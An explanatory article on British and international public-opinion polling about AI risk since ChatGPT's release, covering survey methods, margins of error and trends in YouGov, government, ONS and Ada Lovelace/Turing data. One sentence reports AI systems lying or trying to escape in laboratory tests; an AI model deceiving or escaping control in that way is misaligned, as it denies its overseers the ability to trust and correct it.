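# British and international polling on AI risk after ChatGPT's release

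## What the surveys measure and when they were taken

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and drafts text, on 30 November 2022. By the following spring, newspapers were running warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day wipe out humanity, alongside more ordinary worries about jobs, fraud and false information. Pollsters in Britain and abroad have since asked the public about all of these. Most started asking only once AI was in the news, so polls that began in 2023 can't show what people thought the year before.

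A few organisations asked the public about AI before ChatGPT's release and have repeated the same questions since. Such a survey is called a tracker, and each round is a wave. Good trackers are scarce. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and still counted the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in the field. The few that exist are the best evidence on whether ChatGPT's release changed public opinion on AI risk, which people in AI safety have argued about since 2023.

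### The fire alarm

The terms of that argument come from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought the students held back for fear of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that there would be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all kinds of tasks. Each advance would be ambiguous, like the smoke, and people would dispute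 what it meant until AGI was very close.

AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* reports that some people saw ChatGPT's release as partly such an alarm, because public awareness rose and a greater focus on AI safety followed. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), similarly wrote that events "like the release of ChatGPT" seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, and that the public had been more receptive to talk of extinction than its staff expected. But MIRI also credited the later model GPT-4 and public statements by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and its evidence was partly the warm reception of Yudkowsky's own interviews and articles. A forum post, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, identified Microsoft's chatbot of February 2023 as the alarm instead.

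In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that humanity had met the warning signs so far with "a collective shrug". They were referring to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and did not discuss ChatGPT's release. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that the attention to AI since ChatGPT's launch had increased public interest in regulating it. The researcher Katja Grace, whose view is summarised in an AISafety.info entry, doubts the comparison of such warnings to a fire alarm, since people often ignore real ones.

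Polls can put this dispute on firmer ground if the questions are narrow enough. Four are within their reach:

- Did concern about AI rise between a wave before 30 November 2022 and a wave after it?
- Was the concern about catastrophe, such as human extinction, or about everyday harm to things like jobs and privacy?
- Did the rise last? Worry that peaked in the summer of 2023 and had gone by 2025 would look more like a news cycle than an alarm.
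- Did AI gain salience? Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how highly it ranks against other issues, when the interviewer has not brought it up.

The four surveys don't measure one part of Yudkowsky's idea, which is that an alarm works because each person knows that the others have heard it. A question about someone's own worries doesn't show what that person believes everyone else thinks. Private concern could rise a good deal while people kept looking to each other to see whether anyone else was worried.

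### How a poll arrives at a figure

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* used a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a list covering the population, such as postal addresses. The polling company Kantar had a standing panel of 24,673 randomly recruited adults in Great Britain. It grouped them by sex, age, education and region and drew a random sample from across those groups, and 4,010 people completed the survey. Most answered online, but Kantar interviewed 252 by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to answer by phone.

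An online quota sample instead uses volunteers. Companies such as YouGov keep large panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and select from them until the sample matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. Most trackers work this way because it is fast and cheap. But people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from everyone else in ways that no quota covers. In surveys about AI, an obvious possibility is that they are more at ease with technology. The UK government's tracker, which the research company Savanta runs for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), partly addresses this with telephone interviews. According to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), Savanta interviewed about 200 "digitally disengaged" people, who make very little use of digital services, in each of the first three waves. DSIT reports their answers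 separately.

However they find their respondents, pollsters then weight the answers. YouGov (2022) interviewed 1,747 adults in January 2022, including 162 aged 18 to 24 and 482 aged 65 or over. It needed 190 and 407 to match the population, so each younger respondent counted as about 1.17 people and each older one as about 0.84. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster knows about and that enough respondents share. The Ada Lovelace and Turing researchers removed the only respondent who gave their sex as "other" from their data, because that person would have carried a very large weight.

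What remains is chance. Two samples from the same population will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, and the margin of error is the usual measure of how much. For a share p in a sample of n people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose that 45% of one sample of 2,000 say they worry about AI, and that 55% of a new sample of 2,000 say so a year later:

- Each figure has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/2,000), or about 2.2 points.
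- The margin on the difference between them is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points.
- The true rise therefore lies somewhere between about 7 and 13 points.

Weighting makes real polls slightly less precise than the basic margin-of-error formula implies. For an American sample of 2,000, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) gives a margin of 2.6 points, while the formula gives 2.2. The margin for a change between two such polls is 3.7 points, so a 10-point rise is well outside it, but a 3-point rise in a share near 50% is within it. Margins are narrower for small shares. The basic formula gives only about 1.5 points for a rise from 5% to 8%, so a 3-point change at that level can be meaningful.

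Strictly, this arithmetic holds only for random samples. Applying it to a panel of volunteers means assuming that weighting has corrected for the ways they differ from the public. Measuring change with a tracker requires only the weaker assumption that the panel's bias stays the same. If the panel leans towards people who like technology by the same amount in 2022 and 2023, the level will be wrong in both years but the change between them will be about right. The measured change becomes unreliable if the panel changes or the pollster alters its method between waves.

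### What the wording does

A prompted question names AI or lists it among the answers, while an open question leaves people to raise it themselves. Open questions are the better test of salience, because a person who has never thought about AI can still tick it on a list. YouGov warned its American readers that merely mentioning a possible cause of extinction makes people likelier to say they are concerned. Almost all the trend data on AI come from prompted questions. The Existential Risk Observatory is an exception, having let American and Dutch respondents answer freely (cited in Rethink Priorities, 2024).

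YouGov asks people which threats they consider "the most likely to cause human extinction" and lets them pick up to three from a list. In 2022 the list included nuclear war, climate change, the bees dying out, an alien invasion and "Robots / artificial intelligence". Because people can pick only three, fewer may choose AI after a war breaks out, even if nobody has become less worried about AI. The question also measures relative likelihood, not worry, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still choose three causes. Respondents in January 2022 had already seen AI mentioned, because an earlier question asked whether technology or the environment was the more likely cause of extinction and gave AI as an example of technology.

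In the same survey, YouGov asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Respondents can say yes to every threat on this question, so answers to the two questions can change by very different amounts in the same wave.

Other trackers use different formats. Ipsos, the international polling company, asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI "make me nervous" (the nervousness item). The government tracker asks people to rate AI's effect on society from 0, very negative, to 10, very positive. Someone who expects AI to cost many office workers their jobs, thinks it will help doctors, and believes that if anything wipes out humanity it will be nuclear war would agree with the Ipsos statement, leave AI off YouGov's list and give it a 5 out of 10. The same person would therefore be counted as concerned, unconcerned and neutral.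 Agree/disagree items have the further problem that some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. For these reasons, 50% on one measure cannot be compared with 20% on another, and only changes in each measure over time mean much.

The Ada Lovelace and Turing researchers gave people a definition of AI, then asked how beneficial and how concerning they found 17 specific uses, from unlocking a phone by facial recognition to autonomous weapons, rather than asking about AI in general. Each person answered about nine of the 17, so the figure for a typical use rests on about half the sample. The survey provides good evidence of public views on everyday harms but little on extinction.

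One YouGov question directly addresses whether people associate AI with catastrophe or everyday harm. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports what first comes to Britons' minds when the topic of AI arises, and the answers include humanity's survival and effects on everyday life. YouGov asked the question twice in 2023 and has no figure from before ChatGPT's release.

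### The series and their dates

A survey wave counts as before or after ChatGPT's release based on its fieldwork dates, when people answered, rather than its publication date, which can be months later. For example, DSIT finished interviews for its fourth wave in August 2024 and published the results in December.

Several of the dates for YouGov's series come from an online catalogue of British polls that touch on religion. YouGov's polls qualify because their list of possible causes of extinction includes "a religious apocalypse". Clive Field's entry *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* covers the 2016 wave, and he has matching entries for 2023 and 2025. YouGov itself describes the extra wave it ran after Russia invaded Ukraine.

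| Series | Population | Sample type and size | Fieldwork before 30 November 2022 | Fieldwork after 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, causes of human extinction | Great Britain | Online quota; 1,581 to 2,225 where known | 11–12 September 2016; 21–23 January 2022; February 2022 | 31 May–1 June 2023; 20–21 January 2025 |
| UK government tracker (DSIT) | UK | Online quota, 4,225 to 4,947, plus a small telephone sample | 29 November 2021–14 January 2022; 27 June–20 July 2022 | 11 August–7 September 2023; 15 July–16 August 2024 |
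| Ipsos AI Monitor | About 30 countries, including Great Britain | Online quota; roughly 20,000 in all | Late 2021 | Yearly from 2023 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute | Great Britain, then UK | Probability; 4,010 in the first wave | First wave began mid-November 2022 | First wave ended December 2022; second wave late 2024 |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Great Britain | Probability; size varies by round | None on this series | From 2023, including 6–31 August 2025 |

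Great Britain excludes Northern Ireland, which has just under 3% of the UK's people. Even if opinion there differed by 20 points, including it would move the overall figure by little more than half a point. The difference in coverage matters slightly for the Ada Lovelace and Turing series. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?*, which presents both datasets, notes that the first wave covered Great Britain and the second covered the whole UK.

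Three of the series (YouGov, the government tracker and Ipsos) have a baseline from before ChatGPT's release. The government tracker's is the best because it has two pre-release waves, about seven months apart, so readers can check whether opinion was already shifting.

Fieldwork for the first Ada Lovelace and Turing wave began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so around 16 November, and continued into December. Some people must therefore have answered after the release. The researchers still treat the results as showing opinion before the surge of interest, which seems fair because few people in Britain can have formed a view of a chatbot that was days old. Both waves used random samples, so the first is a usable baseline for views on everyday harms.

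The ONS series starts too late to measure the immediate reaction to ChatGPT's release. It can still help show whether concern lasted. It can also help measure salience, because the ONS asks about AI in the same survey in which it asks people to name the important issues facing the country (ONS, 2025). DSIT's newer Public Engagement Survey is later still, and its first year of DSIT fieldwork ran from November 2025 to March 2026.

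Even the three true baselines leave wide gaps around ChatGPT's release. The government tracker has no data between July 2022 and August 2023. YouGov has none between February 2022 and 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction made headlines, and Ipsos has a gap of about a year and a half. ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio all came during those gaps. A rise across any of them therefore dates a change in opinion only to within a year or so, and cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of later events.

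## YouGov polls on AI as a threat to humanity

When YouGov first asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, in September 2016, 5% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence". In early 2022 the share was 7%. At the end of May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, it was 17%, and YouGov (2023) reported that no other cause's share had risen since February 2022.

| Fieldwork | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | A pandemic | Want government plans for AI threats |
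|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 30% | 43% |
| February 2022 | 7% | 61% | 41% | – | – |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% | 64% |

The last column comes from a separate question, on contingency plans.

The rise from 7% to 17% in the share choosing AI is too large to be due to chance. With 1,747 respondents in January 2022 and 2,076 in 2023, the margin of error on the change is about 2 points either way. The three-choice limit doesn't explain the rise either. The share choosing nuclear war fell from 61% to 55%, which could have freed some choices for AI, but in January 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine, only 43% chose nuclear war and 7% chose AI. Many people also had choices left over. The shares in YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) add up to 203%, and 86% of respondents named at least one cause, so those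 who answered made about 2.4 choices each on average.

YouGov's January 2022 list left out a zombie apocalypse, which was an option in 2016 and, according to Field's catalogue entry, again in 2023. It was among the least popular answers in 2016, at 2%, so its absence can't have mattered much.

### Support for contingency plans was already rising

The share of Britons who said the government should be developing contingency plans for threats from AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 16-point rise between 2016 and January 2022 came before ChatGPT's release, and YouGov noted in 2022 that it was the biggest change for any threat since 2016. Support for pandemic planning rose by 11 points over the same period, which included the Covid-19 pandemic.

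Some of the later rise might have happened anyway, because support had already grown by about 3 points a year between 2016 and January 2022. At that pace it would have reached about 47% by the end of May 2023, 17 points below the actual figure. This estimate is rough because two readings don't show whether support climbed steadily or jumped in, say, 2021. If it was already climbing quickly by 2022, the earlier trend could explain more of the later rise.

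Support for planning against other threats also rose between January 2022 and 2023, though by much less: 5 points for meteorites, 3 for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, and 9 for nuclear war. People may have become somewhat keener on planning in general, but that would explain only a few points of the 21-point rise for AI.

Answers to the question about government plans could shift more easily than answers to the extinction question. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and in January 2022, 24% didn't know whether the government should plan for AI threats, compared with 11% for climate change. Some people will also support a plan for almost anything. In the same survey, 15% wanted one for an alien invasion. The 64% support for AI plans is therefore a poor guide to how many Britons thought AI really endangered humanity, although the growth in support is still informative.

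### ChatGPT or the experts' warnings

The timing of YouGov's 2023 fieldwork makes it hard to isolate ChatGPT's effect. YouGov began interviewing on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polled Americans about the statement a few days later, noted that prominent figures in the AI industry and in AI research had signed it.

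Respondents who had followed the news had therefore just seen a statement about extinction that placed AI beside two other items on YouGov's list. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the same comparison when he promised that the government was looking at the matter carefully. The news could have affected answers to the question about plans even more directly, since the statement called for action and Sunak was talking about what the government would do.

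A few days of headlines could plausibly move the poll by 10 points, since responses to the same question had shifted further, and nearly as fast, the year before. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and YouGov repeated its January questions before the end of the month. The share choosing nuclear war had risen 18 points, from 43% to 61%, while YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged. Support for nuclear contingency plans rose by 8 points, to 87%.

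The Ukraine figures show that answers to this question change quickly after frightening news about a particular threat. They don't show that such changes fade, since the share naming nuclear war was still 55% fifteen months later and, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), 62% in January 2025. But the war was still going on, and a statement by experts has no obvious equivalent of a continuing war.

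The January 2025 wave ought to show whether AI's gain lasted, but campaigners' accounts of it, including Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, are about nuclear war and give no figure for AI. The closest substitute is YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which put the same question to 1,128 US citizens in August 2025; 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. A similar figure in another country two years later makes it less likely that the 17% was a one-week spike, but it is weak evidence about Britain.

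The experts' warnings look like the more direct cause of the 2023 rise, because their statement was about the end of humanity, which a program that drafts emails doesn't by itself suggest. Yet the warnings might have got little coverage if ChatGPT hadn't already made AI a big story. YouGov's series can't show how much of the 10-point rise came from each, and the two causes may not be separable even in principle. A wave in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become familiar but before the statement, would have helped a lot.

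### Expectations and first thoughts stayed put

Although more Britons now put AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, the 2023 survey found no real change in the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime. That share was 9% in January 2022 (2% "very likely" and 7% "somewhat likely"), and YouGov gives the range as 9–11%. Most people who added AI to their list seem to have changed their view of how humanity might end without coming to think extinction more likely in their lifetime.

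This measure is fairly insensitive, though. War in Europe barely moved expectations of extinction either, even though the share choosing nuclear war was 12 points higher in 2023 than in January 2022. The question covers all causes at once, and 57% of respondents already answered "very unlikely" in January 2022. Someone who went from thinking AI harmless to thinking it had a 5% chance of killing everyone could still give that answer.

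Britons' associations with AI also barely changed during 2023. In May, 17% said they thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, and 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as changes to jobs and society. (This 17% is separate from the 17% who picked AI from the extinction list.) YouGov asked again in November, when the UK government hosted its AI Safety Summit and newspapers were again full of warnings about humanity's future, and the figures were 18% and 50%. YouGov reported that attitudes on every other question in the survey had also stayed constant.

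The May fieldwork probably came before the extinction statement, which appeared on 30 May. If so, neither the statement nor the five months of coverage that followed changed what Britons first associated with AI. They had heard the warnings, and many selected AI from a list of ways humanity might end, but most still thought of AI in terms of jobs and daily life.

### Superintelligence and the polls since 2023

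In December 2023 YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain whether they were comfortable or uncomfortable with AI at different levels of intelligence. For an AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% uncomfortable. The split was 37% to 50% for an AI with human-level intelligence and 26% to 60% for one more intelligent than the average person. Asked about artificial general intelligence, 43% thought its arrival would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better.

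In the same survey, YouGov asked how a superintelligence, an AI more capable than even the smartest humans, would treat people. Of those surveyed, 42% said "poorly", 15% said "well", and 43% chose neither.

YouGov has no earlier results for any of these questions, so the answers can't show a trend. They show that unease depends heavily on how capable the AI is. A person can be happy with today's chatbots but alarmed by what might replace them, so respondents asked about "AI" in general have to decide which they are rating.

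In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (the parts fall a point short because of rounding). Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned. In the same survey, 34% said they used AI tools frequently, so evidently some frequent users were also concerned.

In 2026 YouGov began using an AI interviewer, a chatbot that asks follow-up questions. In April it interviewed 1,263 panel members, starting by asking what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Safety and catastrophic risk came up in 26% of the interviews, compared with 31% for employment and 53% for help with everyday tasks. The catastrophic category covered military uses of AI as well as loss of control and threats to humanity's existence. The participants had chosen to chat with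 an AI about AI, and YouGov says they don't represent the country.

YouGov got different answers when it used the same tool to ask what impact AI would have on the UK over the next 10 years. The themes it reported included jobs, misinformation, healthcare and military uses, but not extinction. Respondents had just answered a question about taxing work done by AI, which would have pointed them towards employment. The end of humanity is also a less natural answer to a question about the UK over 10 years than to a request for a message to the heads of AI companies.

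Worry about AI was still growing that autumn, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of warnings about the technology. "Impact" is a broad term, however. A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that concerns centred on privacy and trust, and that half the public used AI every week.

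### How 9%, 17% and 75% can all be true

The lowest estimate of British concern comes from an open-ended question. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to categorise the replies, then checked the results by hand. After weighting, they estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

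In YouGov's polls, 9% of Britons name AI unprompted as one of the top three threats to humanity, 17% pick it from a list, and 75% say they are concerned when asked about it directly. Some of the gap may reflect real change between 2023 and 2025, when the polls took place, but most of it probably comes from differences between the questions. Both the 9% and the 17% had to rank AI among the top three threats, and the 9% also had to think of it without help. The 75% only had to be at least somewhat concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat, which might be well short of extinction, and they didn't have to rank it against anything else.

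A person could think nuclear war, climate change and another pandemic are the most likely causes of human extinction, and also find it unsettling that AI companies are trying to build machines cleverer than people. These views are consistent, and they would put that person in the 75% but in neither of the other groups. Another person might never think about AI, but see it on YouGov's list after ticking nuclear war and climate change and decide that it sounds plausible. That person would be in the 17% but not in the 9%.

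Nearly everyone in Elsey and Moss's open survey gave three answers, whereas the YouGov totals suggest that most people picked about two. All else being equal, every threat should therefore have been more common in the open survey. Climate change (58% against 38%) and pandemics (37% against 29%) were, but AI was less common (9% against 17%). Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of extinction from AI until someone suggests it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, in which case seeing AI on a list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer.

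The second explanation is close to Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room, in which people keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. If it were right, a list would reveal concern that people had been hiding. But the first explanation seems more likely, because typing a word into an anonymous online form is not very embarrassing.

### Shallow answers and real change

A common objection to all these figures is that they don't measure beliefs. On this view, most people have never thought about whether AI might wipe out humanity, so they come up with an answer on the spot when a pollster asks. The answer may depend on the wording or that morning's news, and it won't affect how they vote or whom they trust. YouGov's own findings give the objection some support, since about half of Britons said at the time of the November 2023 summit that they had little or no understanding of what AI is or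 of the issues around it.

This is a strong reason to distrust the levels. One question in December 2025 is not enough to show that three quarters of Britons fear an AI catastrophe. It is a weaker reason to distrust the trends. If people were making up answers at random, the same question put to similar samples should give about the same result each time, as it did for AI between 2016 and early 2022. Something must have changed for the share choosing AI to rise from 7% to 17%, even if it was only how easily the idea came to mind.

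American data are further evidence against the answers being pure noise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Random answers wouldn't produce a 19-point rise in one group and none in the other. But the split also suggests that people may be taking cues from their own political side, which fits the complaint that the answers are shallow. If so, the rise is real but could reverse if those cues reversed.

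## British surveys of AI's everyday benefits and harms

Savanta surveyed people for the UK government's tracker before and after ChatGPT's release. In June and July 2022, a few months before the release, it asked 4,320 people online how they expected AI to affect jobs, healthcare and daily life. It asked 4,225 people the same questions in August 2023. Expectations had worsened for all four effects covered in both waves, most of all for jobs. The figures below come from DSIT's reports on the second wave (2022) and the third (2023).

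| Expected effect of AI on | Positive, mid-2022 | Positive, August 2023 | Negative, mid-2022 | Negative, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of day-to-day tasks | 59% | 52% | – | – |
| Healthcare | 57% | 51% | – | – |
| How fairly society treats people | 29% | 22% | 28% | 31% |
| Job opportunities for people like them | 33% | 22% | 34% | 43% |

Optimism about three of the four effects fell by 6 or 7 points, which looks like a general cooling towards AI. Optimism about jobs fell by 11 points. The margin of error on each change is about 2 points. The shift had changed little by the summer of 2024, when DSIT reported that 40% expected AI to harm job opportunities and 52% expected it to help healthcare.

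People's overall view of AI changed less. On the tracker's scale from 0 to 10 for AI's effect on society, 25% gave a score of 3 or lower in August 2023, up from 20% or 21% the year before (DSIT's reports differ by a point). The share giving 8 or more fell from 16% to 14%. Many people evidently came to expect AI to cause problems for jobs without rating its overall effect on society lower.

AI also became more familiar. The share who had heard of it rose from 89% to 95% between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and the share who said they could explain it at least partly rose from 57% to 66%, then to 71% in 2024. But according to DSIT, 63% already said they could do so in the tracker's first wave at the end of 2021 (50% partly and 13% in detail), so the gain from then to August 2023 was only about 3 points.

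The share who could explain AI fell by three times the margin of error, although nothing obvious happened in early 2022 to reduce people's understanding of it. Savanta excluded first-wave respondents from the second wave so that nobody would have learned about AI from the earlier questionnaire. Whatever the cause, the tracker's results can evidently change by 6 or 7 points without any big news about AI. The 5-point rise in low scores is therefore weak evidence of a real change, while the 11-point fall in optimism about jobs is more convincing.

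### "Scary", and the risks people picked

Savanta asked every respondent who had heard of AI to type one word for how they felt about it. DSIT reports how many people gave each word, but the number of valid answers varied between waves, so percentages are better for comparing them.

| Word | Mid-2022 (3,132 answers) | August 2023 (3,453 answers) | Summer 2024 (3,225 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scary" | 292 (9.3%) | 423 (12.3%) | 444 (13.8%) |
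| "Worried" or "worry" | 171 (5.5%) | 240 (7.0%) | 289 (9.0%) |
| "Robot" | 228 (7.3%) | 151 (4.4%) | 103 (3.2%) |

"Scary" rose 3 points between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release, about twice the margin of error, and "robot" fell 3. DSIT suggests that people were moving from sensational ideas of AI to a more realistic understanding. If so, the rise in "scary" indicates that the change didn't reassure them.

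Some people who typed "scary" had a positive view of AI. In 2023, "scary" was also the most common word among people who scored AI's effect on society at 8 or more, with 53 mentions to 42 for "interest". People who scored AI's effect at 3 or lower used the word 140 times, so the remaining 230 or so mentions must have come from people with middling scores or no view. Positive feelings also grew from a low base, with 53 people typing "good" in 2023 and 116 in 2024.

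The 2023 wave added a list of risks to society, from which respondents could choose up to three. They most often chose job losses (45%), followed by a loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Fewer chose decisions that humans can't understand (23%) or biased and unfair outcomes (14%), which AI systems were already producing.

DSIT thought the answers about existential risk probably reflected the subject's visibility in the preceding months. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no 2022 figure to check it against. The 34% for loss of control is twice the share who had picked AI on YouGov's extinction question that summer, but Savanta's list contained only AI risks, and losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone.

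### How new cut-offs reversed a headline

In its report on the 2023 wave, DSIT said that 14% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 25% expected a negative one. In its report on the 2024 wave, the figures were 43% positive and 33% negative. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that the British had changed their minds about AI within a year.

But DSIT had changed what counted as positive and negative. Up to 2023, scores of 8 to 10 were positive, 4 to 7 neutral and 0 to 3 negative. In 2024, DSIT counted 6 to 10 as positive, only 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as negative, and explained this in a footnote. A made-up set of answers shows how much difference that makes:

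| Score | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people (invented) | 25% | 8% | 20% | 30% | 14% | 3% |

- With the old cut-offs, 14% are positive, 58% neutral and 25% negative.
- With the new cut-offs, 44% are positive, 20% neutral and 33% negative.

In this example, an 11-point lead for the pessimists becomes an 11-point lead for the optimists, although nobody has changed their answer. This happens because many more people answered 6 or 7, and so move from neutral to positive, than answered 4, and so move from neutral to negative.

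The invented answers also match both published results to within a point. DSIT's actual figures for 2024 were 43% positive, 20% neutral and 33% negative. The two published results are therefore consistent with no change in opinion between 2023 and 2024, but they don't prove it, since other sets of answers would fit the 2024 figures equally well. Applying the same cut-offs to the score-by-score results for both waves would largely show whether opinion changed. Two smaller differences would remain, because the 2024 question also asked about AI's effect on respondents personally and the 2023 percentages left out people who had never heard of AI.

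The new cut-offs are fairer than the old ones, which accounted for some of the pessimism in the earlier reports. The old system counted three scores as positive and four as negative, so a public spread evenly across all 11 scores would have been reported as 27% positive and 36% negative.

DSIT doesn't itself compare the 2023 and 2024 ratings for the online sample, but it does compare waves for the digitally disengaged, where the changes are much bigger. DSIT reports that among people in this group who had heard of AI, the share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Few of them can have tried ChatGPT, since many don't use email. If the rise is real, their worries probably came from the news or from other people.

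There are reasons to doubt its size. In the 2022 online survey, 28% of the people least familiar with digital services gave AI a low score, which makes the 3% among telephone respondents look surprisingly low. The samples are also very small. DSIT's 2024 figures for this group, 43% positive and 34% negative, come from 77 people, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### The Public Engagement Survey

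DSIT's newer figures come from its Public Engagement Survey, which 30,698 people aged 16 and over completed between November 2025 and March 2026. DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses and invited up to four adults at each to answer online or, in some cases, on paper. In 25% of households, at least one person replied.

The most common worry about AI was inaccurate information, at 74%. Privacy and security followed at 69%, the spread of false or misleading information at 64%, job losses at 63%, deliberately misleading images or videos at 62%, and damage to people's ability to think creatively or critically at 57%. Only 3% had no concerns.

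Support for new laws was high. Respondents said whether they agreed that government legislation was needed for each of four purposes:

- 80% agreed that it was needed to make AI systems safer.
- 78% agreed for transparency about how companies develop AI.
- 71% agreed for preventing AI from replacing jobs.
- 71% agreed for reducing bias.

As with YouGov's question about contingency plans, respondents could agree without having to give anything up. Still, at least half strongly agreed on three of the four, and 49% strongly agreed on bias.

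This survey's results can't be compared directly with those from the tracker's four earlier waves because the response options differ. In the 2022 and 2023 tracker waves and in the new survey, 58% of people scored AI's effect on society between 4 and 7. But the new scale runs from 1 to 10, so it has no exact midpoint, and 5 is now slightly on the negative side. In the new survey, 63% worried about job losses, compared with 45% in the tracker, but tracker respondents could choose only three risks.

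The samples differ as well. In the tracker's online sample, 60% said in the summer of 2024 that they had used an AI chatbot in the past three months. In the Public Engagement Survey, more than a year later, 56% had used AI that produces human-like text or speech. The later figure is probably lower because the tracker's online volunteers are keener on technology than the public as a whole, or because some of them counted the simpler chatbots that banks and shops use for customer service, rather than because chatbot use fell. DSIT treats 2025/2026 as the first year of the Public Engagement Survey and draws no trend from it.

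### A later rise in concern

The ONS first asked its questions about AI in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Opinion barely changed over the next nine months, but by June 2026 it had become much more negative. The first two rows below are from the ONS, and the third is calculated from them.

| | November 2023 | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% | 38% |
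| Don't know | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| More risks than benefits, among people with a view | 30% | 28% | 40% |

In June 2026, 13% saw more benefits than risks and 43% thought the two were equal. Undecided people making up their minds could explain only part of the rise in concern, because "don't know" fell by only 5 points after August 2024 while "more risks" rose by 13.

People's expectations for themselves changed in a similar way. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. Over the whole period, the share who agreed hardly changed (38% to 36%), while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%.

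The ONS shows respondents a definition of AI before these questions and has changed it several times. After August 2024, it added self-driving vehicles as an example. That could have made AI sound more dangerous, since driverless cars are among the least popular uses of AI in Britain. But the definition stayed the same between August 2025 and June 2026, when the share of respondents who disagreed that AI would be of benefit rose by 7 points, so the wording doesn't explain that part of the change.

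When the ONS asked people which negative effects AI could have on their lives, 81% chose difficulty telling whether news or information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

In June 2026, more than half of adults named each of eight issues facing the UK, with the cost of living highest at 88%. Employment was one of the eight, but AI was not. The share naming employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI may have contributed, but so would any weakening of the job market, and the ONS bulletin doesn't report why people chose employment. A useful first step in finding out would be to compare how people who named employment and people who didn't answered the question about AI's risks. In the government tracker's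 2022 wave, 2% named the use of data and AI as one of the most important issues facing the country, compared with 57% who named the economy.

### Concern about named uses

A late 2022 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found that opinions of AI differed widely by use. For example, 88% considered AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan beneficial, while 72% considered driverless cars concerning.

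They repeated the survey between 25 October and 24 November 2024 with 3,513 people. They cut the list from 17 uses to eight so that everyone could answer questions about all of them. Six came from the first survey, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

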